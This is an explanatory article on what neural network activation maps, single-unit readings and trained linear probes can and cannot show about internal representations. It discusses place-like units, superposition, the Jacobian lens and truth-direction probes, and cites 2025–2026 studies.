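# What neural activation maps can and cannot reveal about internal representations

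## What an activation map is and what a claim of representation adds to it

An activation map is a display or readout that relates the internal activity of a neural network to something outside it, such as a position in a room, a date, a colour or the part of an image that shows a dog. Neuroscientists drew such maps of animal brains long before artificial networks were widely used. Researchers now make them for image classifiers, language models and robot controllers, usually to support a claim that "the network represents X". That claim can mean several different things, and a map that is good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

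### What there is to map

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. For a given input, each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers that reach it. The activations of one layer form an activation vector. For a layer of 4,096 units, this vector is a list of 4,096 numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) starts from this picture. Two inputs whose points lie close together have produced similar activity in that layer.

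Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Every token has its own vector, and each layer updates that vector, partly with material from earlier tokens. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its update at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

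h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where the attention part brings in material from other positions and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) works on each position separately. Layers add to the stream; they do not replace it. A property that an early layer has written there can therefore stay readable many layers later, whether or not anything further on makes use of it. The residual stream also has no operation that singles out its individual axes, so researchers often look for a direction, a line in activation space along which a property varies, instead of a single unit. Vision transformers treat an image in much the same way as text: they cut it into squares and keep one vector, a patch token, for each square.

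### Three things called a map

Some activation maps follow a grid built into the network. A convolutional network slides the same small filter across an image and stores the filter's activation at every position in a grid called a feature map. Activity in the top left corner of the map comes from the top left corner of the image. The primary visual cortex has a similar physical layout. Neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, so the cortical surface carries a stretched copy of the scene. In a convolutional network, the match between grid and image comes from the design and is present even when the weights are random, so only what the filter responds to can be a finding.

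A tuning map plots one unit's activation against a variable in the world. The researcher picks the variable, presents inputs that cover its range, and records the unit's activation at each value. The best-known examples come from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus of rats and other mammals that fire most when the animal is in a certain location. A place cell's map looks like a floor plan with a hot spot on it, but the experimenter supplies the floor plan, and the cells need not be arranged in the tissue in the same order as the places. *Neural Representations Unobserved*, an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, describes an account on which the relation that matters among place cells is which cells tend to activate which others.

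The remaining kind is a layout in activation space. Each input is a point whose coordinates are calculated from its activation vector. The calculation may use principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, or a probe, a small model that learns to predict a chosen property from the activations while the network stays fixed. For example, one such map plots city names as points that form the shape of the continents. The network contains no such flat layout. With a probe, the researcher has also fitted the calculation to make its output resemble the target.

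Authors do not keep these senses apart, and the term "activation map" itself moves between them. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot controllers, uses it for the average activation vector at each value of a concept, with all other concepts held fixed:

φᵢ(v; c) = E(a | zᵢ = v, all other z = c)

Here a is the activation vector, zᵢ is the concept under study, v is its value, and c is the values of everything else. For a single unit, this is a tuning curve. For the whole vector, it is a path through activation space, such as two points for a gripper that is open or shut, a curve for a distance, or an arc for the angle of a wrist.

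### From information to use as a map

People commonly use the word "represents" to make any of five claims. From weakest to strongest, they are that the information is present, that a simple readout can reach it, that its geometry resembles what it stands for, that the network uses it, and that the network uses it as a map, picture or scale. The main structure of this ordering comes from *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), in which philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists work together to sort out what their fields mean by the word.

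Presence requires only that the activations depend statistically on the property. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, measure it as I(s; r)/H(s), the share of uncertainty about a feature s that knowing the response r removes. Baker and colleagues point out that, in this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A representation in this sense also cannot be wrong. For example, someone who puts on prism glasses and reaches to the wrong side of a cup has just as much information about the cup in their visual system as before. And since processing cannot add information about an input, no layer of an image classifier can score higher than the raw pixels on this measure.

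A claim of readability adds a limit on the readout, usually that it be linear (a weighted sum of the activations). Object identity is already present in the output of the retina, but no simple readout can recover it until later stages of the visual system reformat it. Readability is worth measuring because it can grow from layer to layer, while information cannot. But it always depends on the reader. The text of an encrypted file is readable only to someone with the key, and a property that a linear probe fails to find may still be there in another format. Some researchers treat readability as sufficient for representation. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines representation as whatever a given readout can recover from the activations, regardless of what caused them. That definition is consistent, but nothing about the network's behaviour follows from it.

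Resemblance requires relations among activations to match relations among the things they represent. Williams cites work by Abdou and colleagues, who gave language models colour terms and compared the activations with a standard coordinate scheme for colours. Terms for similar colours produced nearby vectors, and the match was modest but statistically significant. An accurate probe does not establish such a match. It reads only a few directions, as the robot study notes, and the path that activations follow as a concept varies can take any shape in the remaining directions without changing the probe's accuracy. In one controller, MolmoBot, the study found two nearly perpendicular codes for distance to the target, one for near distances and one for far. Erasing the far directions ruined the reading of far distances but left near ones intact. An accurate readout of distance could easily be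 mistaken for evidence that the network uses a single code.

To say that a network uses information is to claim that changing the information changes the output in the expected way. Information can be readable from a system's activity without being used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized it. There is evidence of use in a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units followed the sentiment of the text. Holding that unit at zero during generation produced negative continuations, and holding it at one produced positive ones. Such an effect doesn't establish which operation the unit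 performs, which is why Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role.

The claim that a network uses something as a map adds that the network uses the relations themselves. Williams divides this into two tests. The first is whether later processing is sensitive to the relations at all. In an example Williams takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their hues might by chance mirror some pattern in the environment, but no process in the brain takes hue as an input. Similarly, in an artificial network, reordering the units of a fully connected layer along with their connections leaves every output unchanged, so the order in which a figure displays those units cannot matter to the computation. The second test is whether success at a task depends on how well the inner relations match the outer ones. Distances between activity patterns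 in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but the match would not help the frog catch flies.

Evidence at this level is scarce and partial. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on language models that name capital cities. At certain layers, the models appeared to add a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers extracted that vector and added it in other contexts, "China" gave "Beijing" and "Somalia" gave "Mogadishu", though the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. This is some reason to think these models are sensitive to one relation between vectors. It does not settle whether they are sensitive to distance in general, which a map of places would need.

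An investigation need not establish the five claims in order. For example, biologists have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a brain region, responds to moving dark spots and drives the snap at prey, but they still disagree about the geometry, format and content of its signal.

The strongest claim asserts what philosophers call a structural representation, an inner item that stands for its target by sharing the target's structure. On a road map, for example, points correspond to towns, and one point being left of another corresponds to one town being west of another. *Neural Representations Unobserved* sets out Paweł Gładziejewski's widely accepted analysis, which has four conditions. The item must be structurally similar to its target. That similarity must guide the system's actions towards the target, so that a worse match makes success less likely. It must be able to do so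 even when the target is out of reach, as when someone in Buenos Aires plans a walk through Tokyo. And the system must be able to detect when the item is wrong. The guidance of action matters most, because with enough freedom in pairing off the parts, almost anything can be structurally similar to almost anything else.

### A case small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network receives a town's east–west position, x, and its north–south position, y. The network's hidden layer has two units, h1 = x and h2 = y, and its output is 2·h1.

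A probe for y learns a weight of 0 for h1 and 1 for h2, and predicts y with an R² of 1. R² is the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. On new data it can be negative, which means the predictions are worse than that guess.

Plotting h1 against h2 for a few hundred towns gives an exact map of the region, with every distance correct. If h2 is then set to zero for every town, the output is still 2x. The network doesn't use the north–south position, even though it can be read perfectly from h2 and is one of the map's two coordinates.

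The network does use x, and it uses it as a scale, because equal steps in h1 always give equal steps in the output. For example, raising h1 from 3 to 5 moves the output from 6 to 10. If the output rule were instead "1 if h1 is above zero, otherwise 0", the network would still use x, but only as a switch, and the plot of the hidden layer would look exactly the same.

The case can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the towns lie along a diagonal coast, so that x and y have a correlation of 0.9. A linear probe on h1 alone predicts y with an R² of 0.81, and changing h1 changes the output. A researcher who never measured x would wrongly conclude from these results that the network uses north–south position. Pohl and colleagues illustrate the same problem with apples. If all the red apples in an experiment are ripe and all the green ones are unripe, a brain response to colour will look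 like a response to ripeness until someone tests a variety that stays green when ripe.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the general form of the unused unit, in which a layer splits into two parts, one part contains a model of the world, and the output depends only on the other. They take this case seriously because a layer can have so many dimensions that some linear readout will probably recover some simple fact about the world. They also require that a world model be "learned", meaning that an equally simple readout could not have recovered it from the input, and "emergent", meaning that the output does not already contain it. In the toy network, x and y both fail the first requirement because the input already contains them. The variable x also fails the second, because it is half the output. So even a clean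 intervention on h1 reveals very little about what the hidden layer accomplished.

### Three comparisons

Three comparisons recur in studies that read properties off activations. They help establish where a readable property comes from, but they don't test whether the network uses it. Testing that requires changing the activations.

An untrained baseline repeats the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Any map that still appears is not a result of training. The toy network would rarely beat this baseline, because a linear probe can almost always recover x and y exactly from two hidden units that mix them with random weights.

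To shuffle the labels, the researcher randomly reassigns the property's values among the inputs and refits the probe. Its score on the training examples then measures how much it can memorize. On new examples, the score should drop to about zero or below. If it does not, something in the set-up is leaking the answers to the probe.

Static embeddings are a particularly important baseline for language models. A static embedding is one fixed vector per word, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The word "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) averaged the vectors of the words in each place name and fitted the usual linear probe, which predicted the coordinates of places it had not seen with an R² between 0.50 and 0.59. Language models did considerably better on the same places.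 But static embeddings alone explained about half of the variance, so a language model's map is evidence of something the model computed only to the extent that it improves on that baseline.

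## Reading one unit at a time

The most direct way to read a network is to pick one unit, record its activation on many inputs, and work out what the inputs with high activations have in common. Feucht and Bau (2024) point out in *Neuron Interpretation* that a single unit may hold a variable the next layer uses, since each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. In language models, researchers mostly study MLP units this way. These units are a more natural choice than the axes of the residual stream because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

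### Charting a unit against a known variable

If the researcher already has a variable in mind, the reading takes the form of a tuning map. For position in a room, each point on the map is the unit's average activation over the views from that position. With K views per position, each in a different direction d, the map of unit i is

Tᵢ(p) = (1/K) · Σ_d aᵢ(p, d)

Averaging the activation at each position removes any variation within that position. Suppose a unit has an activation of 24 when a certain poster is in view and 0 otherwise, and the poster can be seen only by facing north in one corner of the room. Averaged over 24 directions, the map has a 1 in that corner and a 0 everywhere else. It looks like the map of a place cell, but if someone hung the poster on another wall, the hot spot would move with it. A tuning map also can't show the effect of anything that stayed constant during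 the recording, such as the lighting.

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love tested how easily such maps arise in networks that have nothing to do with navigation. They moved a simulated agent over a 17-by-17 grid of positions in a virtual laboratory. At each position, the agent took 24 pictures, turning 15 degrees each time, for a total of 6,936 views. They passed these views one at a time through two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer, all designed for object recognition. They used each network both trained and with random weights. None of the networks received information about speed, heading or earlier views.

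They then sorted the units by criteria from neuroscience. A patch of high activity counted as a place field if it covered at least 10 pixels of the tuning map and at most half of the room. For head direction, they drew an arrow in each of the 24 directions, with a length equal to the unit's average activation in that direction, and averaged the arrows. A unit that responds equally in all directions has an average arrow of length zero. For borders, they scored each unit by comparing its activity near each wall with its activity in the middle of the room, and counted it as a border unit if the score exceeded 0.5.

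Many units in VGG-16 met these criteria, in early layers as well as late ones, and most of the units responded to a mixture of variables, often position and heading together. Units of this kind also appeared in the networks with random weights. This can happen because neighbouring positions give similar views, so even a random weighted sum of the pixels tends to change smoothly across the room. If the unit then sets everything below a threshold to zero, the remaining activity often forms a patch on the map.

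Spatial information could also be read from whole layers. Linear probes, even on untrained networks, predicted position, heading and distance to the nearest wall at locations not used to fit them. Their errors were well below those from guessing at random or always guessing the middle of the range. Luo and colleagues then ranked the units by how closely they resembled place, border or head-direction cells, removed the top ones, and fitted new probes to the rest. This hurt the predictions no more than removing the same number of units at random. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original probes did more damage, so the units with the most striking maps were not the ones that contributed most to the predictions. Some decoding survived even when most of the high-weight units were gone.

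The paper's title extends this conclusion to animals, and the *eLife* reviewers objected mainly to that step. One suspected that the room was a special case, because its walls carried distinctive patterns that simple visual filters could tell apart. This reviewer also pointed out that place and head-direction cells in rodents persist in darkness, where a network driven only by images would lose its spatial tuning. Another reviewer noted that when experimenters move a visual landmark, an animal's head-direction cells rotate together and keep their angles to each other, including the cells that point away from the landmark. Units that each respond to some visual feature would not do this. The reviewer added that most of the spatial units in VGG-16 depended on heading and few were tuned to place alone, unlike in the hippocampus.

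That reviewer also argued that the paper needed to show that the recordings from animals are no better than the control, not just that a control can produce place-like units. The reviewer further objected that refitting a probe after removing units does not test spatial cognition. Such a test would require removing the units from a network that navigates and measuring how well it still does so. Researchers have already done causal experiments of this type on animals, which the paper did not address.

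In a provisional response, the authors said they had proposed a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain, so they did not need to account for every finding about rodents. They argued that claims about special cell types should first outperform a simple alternative, and they planned further experiments with blurred images and altered rooms. They also rejected the charge that fitting spatial probes had turned the classifiers into navigation systems, since linear readouts are standard in neuroscience and the untrained networks gave similar results. They seem to be right about the probes, and the tuning maps did not involve one. The comparison with the brain remains open. For artificial networks, though, the experiment shows that a place-like tuning map is very weak evidence of a spatial system until the researcher has drawn the same maps for an untrained copy and checked each heading separately.

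### Strongest inputs and synthesised inputs

Many properties, such as being about dogs or using legal language, have no natural axis to plot a unit's activation against. To study a unit that might respond to such a property, researchers usually sort a large collection of inputs by the unit's activation and inspect the top few dozen. A person or a language model then briefly describes what these inputs have in common. Unlike a tuning map, this procedure can reveal properties that nobody thought of in advance.

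A list of the inputs that activate a unit most strongly leaves out most of the unit's range. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata mentions a unit in a language model that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. The top of the list would contain only the Titanic. The list also depends on the dataset used to produce it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) cite earlier work in which descriptions of units changed with the dataset.

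Strong inputs can also share properties that have no effect on the unit, such as the grass under every dog in a collection of photographs. Feature visualization tries to get around this by constructing an input from scratch. The researcher starts with random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this several hundred times or more. The aim is to find

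x* = argmax [aᵢ(x) − λR(x)]

where R is a penalty on unnatural images, for example on very fine-grained patterns, and λ sets its strength. Without such a penalty, the procedure tends to end in something that looks like noise to a person but produces a very high activation. The final image therefore depends on the researcher's choice of penalty as well as on the unit. It is also a single image, so if two quite different patterns both activate the unit, one run will usually find just one of them.

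A deeper problem is that the network may process synthesised images differently from natural ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that this can happen by modifying a network. They added a small circuit that could distinguish photographs from images being synthesised. The circuit left a unit's response to photographs unchanged but made the unit follow a different target during synthesis, so the procedure produced a picture that the researchers had chosen and that was unrelated to the unit's normal role.

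Nobody builds such circuits into an ordinary network, so the researchers also examined an unmanipulated one. Layer by layer, they compared the activations for synthesised images with those for photographs of the same class. Through much of the network, these activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes, and they became similar only towards the end. Two inputs can therefore strongly activate the same unit through different processing in earlier layers. When that happens, the synthesised image reveals little about how the network arrives at its response to a photograph.

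Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the best and worst inputs for a unit allow reliable predictions about other inputs only under very strong assumptions. A linear unit meets them. If a(x) = w·x + b and the inputs lie within a ball around a known centre, then the best input lies in the direction of w, and the highest and lowest activations fix the length of w and the value of b. That determines the unit's activation on every input. Real units in deep layers are not linear functions of the pixels. One could assume instead that the activation changes by at most L for each unit of distance between images, which gives

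a(x) ≥ a(x*) − L·‖x − x*‖

This bound is useful only when L is small or x is close to the synthesised image, and photographs are usually far from it. A synthesised image is best treated as a guess about what the unit responds to, and tested on natural inputs with and without the suspected pattern.

### Units with several apparent meanings

Sometimes the inputs that activate a unit most strongly seem to have nothing in common. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. No short description fits it, and a high activation does not show which kind of input caused it.

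Superposition became the leading explanation. This is the hypothesis that a network with more features to store than units gives them overlapping directions. A layer with two units can hold three features if it places them 120 degrees apart, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later unit takes the weighted sum along that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. If only the first feature is present, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, the correct values. If the first two are present together, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads as 0.5 instead of 1. This works well as long as the features rarely occur together, but it makes both units polysemantic. Because features share a unit only because they seldom occur together, they need not be related in meaning.

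A polysemantic unit does not have to come from superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains. Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, occupy two units in the form

h₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

Each unit responds to both features because the features don't line up with the units, but there are enough units to represent both, and a weighted sum recovers each feature exactly. Something like this may be true of AlexNet, another early image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared explanations of AlexNet based on single units with explanations based on principal components. The single-unit explanations accounted for less of the network's function and were harder for people to understand. Principal components are at right angles to each other, so finding these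 better axes didn't require assuming that features overlap.

Cammarata recalls two early studies of language models, both from 2023, that had discouraging results. In one, of a small single-layer model, the median unit scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the other, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of units counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of features from the activations.

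### The case that units were readable all along

Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, helped produce the original evidence for superposition and argues in the essay that the field, Cammarata included, misread it. Part of that evidence was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog units. The researchers took this to mean that the network had stored the car there for later units to recover. Cammarata now says that no later unit uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that Cammarata traced the unit for cats and cars to a V shape common to both.

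A shared shape is a better explanation than coincidence only if it predicts something new. Almost any two categories share some visual property, and an analyst who looks long enough will find it. If the unit responds to V shapes, a plain V and other objects containing a V should activate it, but a car photographed from the side should not.

The essay's more general evidence comes from retraining. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the architecture that overloaded the late layers, and says weak tools for inspecting them made the problem worse. With an improved architecture but the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is a good test of the two explanations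 because superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated features into each unit. Instead, the smaller networks had coarser units. For example, one unit covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate units for particular kinds.

For language models, the main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A unit's activation in such a model can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In smaller samples Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, at least when their activations were strong.

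The percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a unit that responded to the letters "iy" early in training, then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. Given its training history, the unit has one job that grew, but someone who saw only the finished unit's strongest inputs could reasonably count two. Cammarata acknowledges this problem, adds that the percentages also depend on how far down the range of activations one looks, and advises against relying on them too precisely. The more important claim is that meanings share a unit because they are related, and how units grow during training is better evidence for that than the percentages are.

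According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, the critics in MIT Technology Review's article mostly disputed how much follows from the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because labelling every unit would not explain how the units combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question.

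Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its many sub-networks ("experts") for each token. They set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts to zero on every pass, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. This partly answers the worry about strongest inputs, because if the weak activations have little effect, a description that covers only the strong ones may cover most of what the unit contributes.

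Tigges and colleagues then tested descriptions that AI agents had written after experimenting on the units. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the unit would fire on a passage, though the comparison passages were random text. Distinguishing a passage about the Titanic from random text is easy, and a harder test would use passages about other ships. In a more demanding test, they removed a unit, which made the model's predictions worse, and replaced its activations with values that a model had guessed from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Finally, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This resembles feature visualization in reverse, because the constructed input tests an existing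 description. Tigges and colleagues still conclude that some units are polysemantic.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether the result about weak activations holds beyond that one model. The post covers 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and asks what share of its MLP units each model must keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 units in the active experts, or 7.8%, and had left untouched another expert that runs on every token. Ordinary models without experts needed more. In the Gemma 3 family, the share was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest. The share falls with size, but the number of units rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even if every unit had a perfect description,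 a full account of how a large model processes one word would therefore be longer than for a small one.

This still does not make learned features the better choice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP units are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so switching to learned features would not necessarily shorten the list of active parts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that people wanted to interpret language models partly to anticipate problems that had not yet appeared, including in situations unlike the training data. Scores on ordinary text are limited evidence about those situations, because a sample is most likely to miss a unit's rarest strong inputs.

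### Reading what a unit writes

All of these methods begin with what makes a unit fire. In a transformer, one can also look at what the unit does next. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, an MLP unit adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The whole MLP therefore contributes

Σᵢ aᵢ(x)·wᵢ

where aᵢ(x) depends on the input and wᵢ never changes. A unit may fire in several unrelated situations, but it can only ever push the residual stream along one line, forwards if the activation is positive and backwards if it is negative. Shone and Dunlap carried out their two studies in the Anthropic Fellows Program and published them in November 2026. In the first, they interpreted these output vectors as well as the inputs.

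To turn an output vector into words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here record how much each number in the final layer's vector changes when a number in the residual stream at an earlier layer ℓ changes slightly. These slopes differ between texts, so the method averages them over 1,000 texts, the positions in each text, and all later positions that the change can affect. The result is one matrix per layer, J_ℓ. The model's own matrix W_U converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Apart from some rescaling, the product W_U·J_ℓ·w therefore ranks tokens by how much adding the vector w would, on average, raise their scores at the current position or later. If "John" tops the list, the vector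 tends to make the model more likely to write "John", even if it does not do so in a given text.

Shone and Dunlap's main example is a unit in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about a tool for cracking passwords and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its output is "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, although its inputs alone would suggest polysemanticity. An automated description of the unit, based on when it activates, does not mention John. The unit has this effect only through negative activations, so a researcher who looked up the words for w instead of −w would get the effect backwards.

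Similarly, Cammarata reports that some of the Titanic unit's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The tool that flagged them had used only the preceding text. A description based on preceding text alone can thus make a unit seem less coherent than it is.

Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result concerns only what a unit writes on a given occasion, so the same unit could still fire on many unrelated inputs. The J-lens may also make outputs look more unified than they are because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it names vectors by single tokens. A password cracker and an evangelist, for example, are the same concept only in the sense that their names share a token. In a late layer, where the model is about to choose its next word, that token may be all the unit's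 output represents, but in the middle of a network it is a cruder label.

The lens is also less reliable in some layers than others. Barez and colleagues put its useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the network, and earlier readings are noisy. Part of the noise comes from the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in a text contribute very noisy slopes. Their revised version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. It was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

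Besides using the lens, Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of units to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so a label from one layer is often accurate in another. They also switched units off to see where models store facts. They usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, but those units generally represented concepts related to that fact. Reading any one of them would give a correct but incomplete picture of how the model recalls the fact.

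The second study used single units to steer a model's behaviour and to detect harmful text. The units were chosen by their strongest inputs, their descriptions and their J-lens readings, without any labelled examples. Adding the units' output vectors to steer the model worked about as well as methods that require training. As detectors, the units generally beat keyword search and similarity search, but they usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

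## Reading a concept with a trained probe

A trained probe can use every unit in a layer at once, so it can detect concepts that no single unit's activation tracks. Barez and colleagues say the method first became popular in 2016–2019, when researchers probed language models for properties such as syntactic category and sentence length. More recently, many researchers have trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, partly in the hope of detecting when a model's output contradicts its own internal information. These probes often score extremely well, but researchers still disagree about what these probes detect.

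### Fitting the probe

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained and tested their simplest probe on 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Half were true and half false, so always answering "true" would be right 50% of the time. They ran the statements through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted the probe to 70% of the statements and tested it on the rest.

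The probe needs one vector per statement. Poulis and colleagues took it from the final token, the full stop, because attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so only the final position can include information from the whole statement. An average over many tokens can work better for longer texts, so Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested their probes on averages in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*.

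The best layer to probe depends on the concept. In Llama, probes for simple facts were almost perfect in early to middle layers, while probes for the truth of sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" became accurate only in much later layers. Researchers therefore usually fit a probe at every layer, choose one layer by its score on a validation set, and report that layer's score on a separate test set. Reporting the best test score from 32 layers would overstate the result, since some layers do well by luck.

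Most researchers fit a logistic regression. Poulis and colleagues write theirs as

p(true | h) = σ(w·(h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where h is the activation vector, μ is the average vector over the training set, and w holds one weight per unit. Training adjusts w until true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones get probabilities near 0. The finished w is what people mean by a "truth direction".

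A difference of means needs no training at all. It subtracts the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones:

w = m_true − m_false

This leaves little room to fit the quirks of particular examples, but it ignores how noisy each unit is. Suppose true and false statements differ by 1 on average in each of two independent units, and the first unit has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 100. The difference of means weights both equally, so noise from the second unit swamps the score. If the activations are normally distributed, a random true statement outscores a random false one only 56% of the time. Linear discriminant analysis, which Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, use as a baseline, corrects for the noise:

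w = Σ⁻¹(m_true − m_false)

Here Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the activations. In the example, the noisy unit now gets a hundredth of the weight, and the 56% rises to 76%. But estimating Σ well takes many examples. Ying and colleagues compared all three methods and chose logistic regression because it carried over well to new kinds of statement.

The percentage in this example is the AUROC, the usual score for a truth probe. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, which still requires information about which statements are true.

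The held-out items also have to differ enough from the training items that a probe can't score well just by recognizing what they share. Bhandari and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each trivia question and kept all the answers to a question in either the training set or the test set, because a probe could otherwise have scored well by recognizing the question.

### What a high score can come from

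A high score shows that something in the activations correlates with the labels, but it may not be the concept. The wording of the examples can predict the labels. Garg (2026) tested for this in *How High Is 0.6?* by training classifiers on the text alone, using counts of short strings of characters and words. These classifiers were near chance on most of the true/false datasets in a well-known study by Marks and Tegmark, but they reached 97–99% on two datasets that compare numbers. For instance, a statement that a number in the nineties is larger than another two-digit number is usually true, so a classifier can usually label it correctly without comparing the numbers. A probe's score of 99% on such statements is therefore almost no evidence that the activations represent truth.

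Transfer to a different subject is much better evidence. When Garg trained a text classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%, while the published probes scored 97%. For a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, however, the text classifier nearly matched the probes, scoring 92–98% against their 94–98%. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' scores cannot show whether the model forms a representation of its user. A text baseline, like Barenholtz's static embeddings, distinguishes information the network computed from information already available in the words.

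A probe can also memorise an answer for each word. In part-of-speech tagging, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, a probe can learn that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb" without reading anything about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabels the whole corpus to match, and trains the same kind of probe on the new labels. "Walk" might now be an adjective wherever it appears. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by learning which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

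selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

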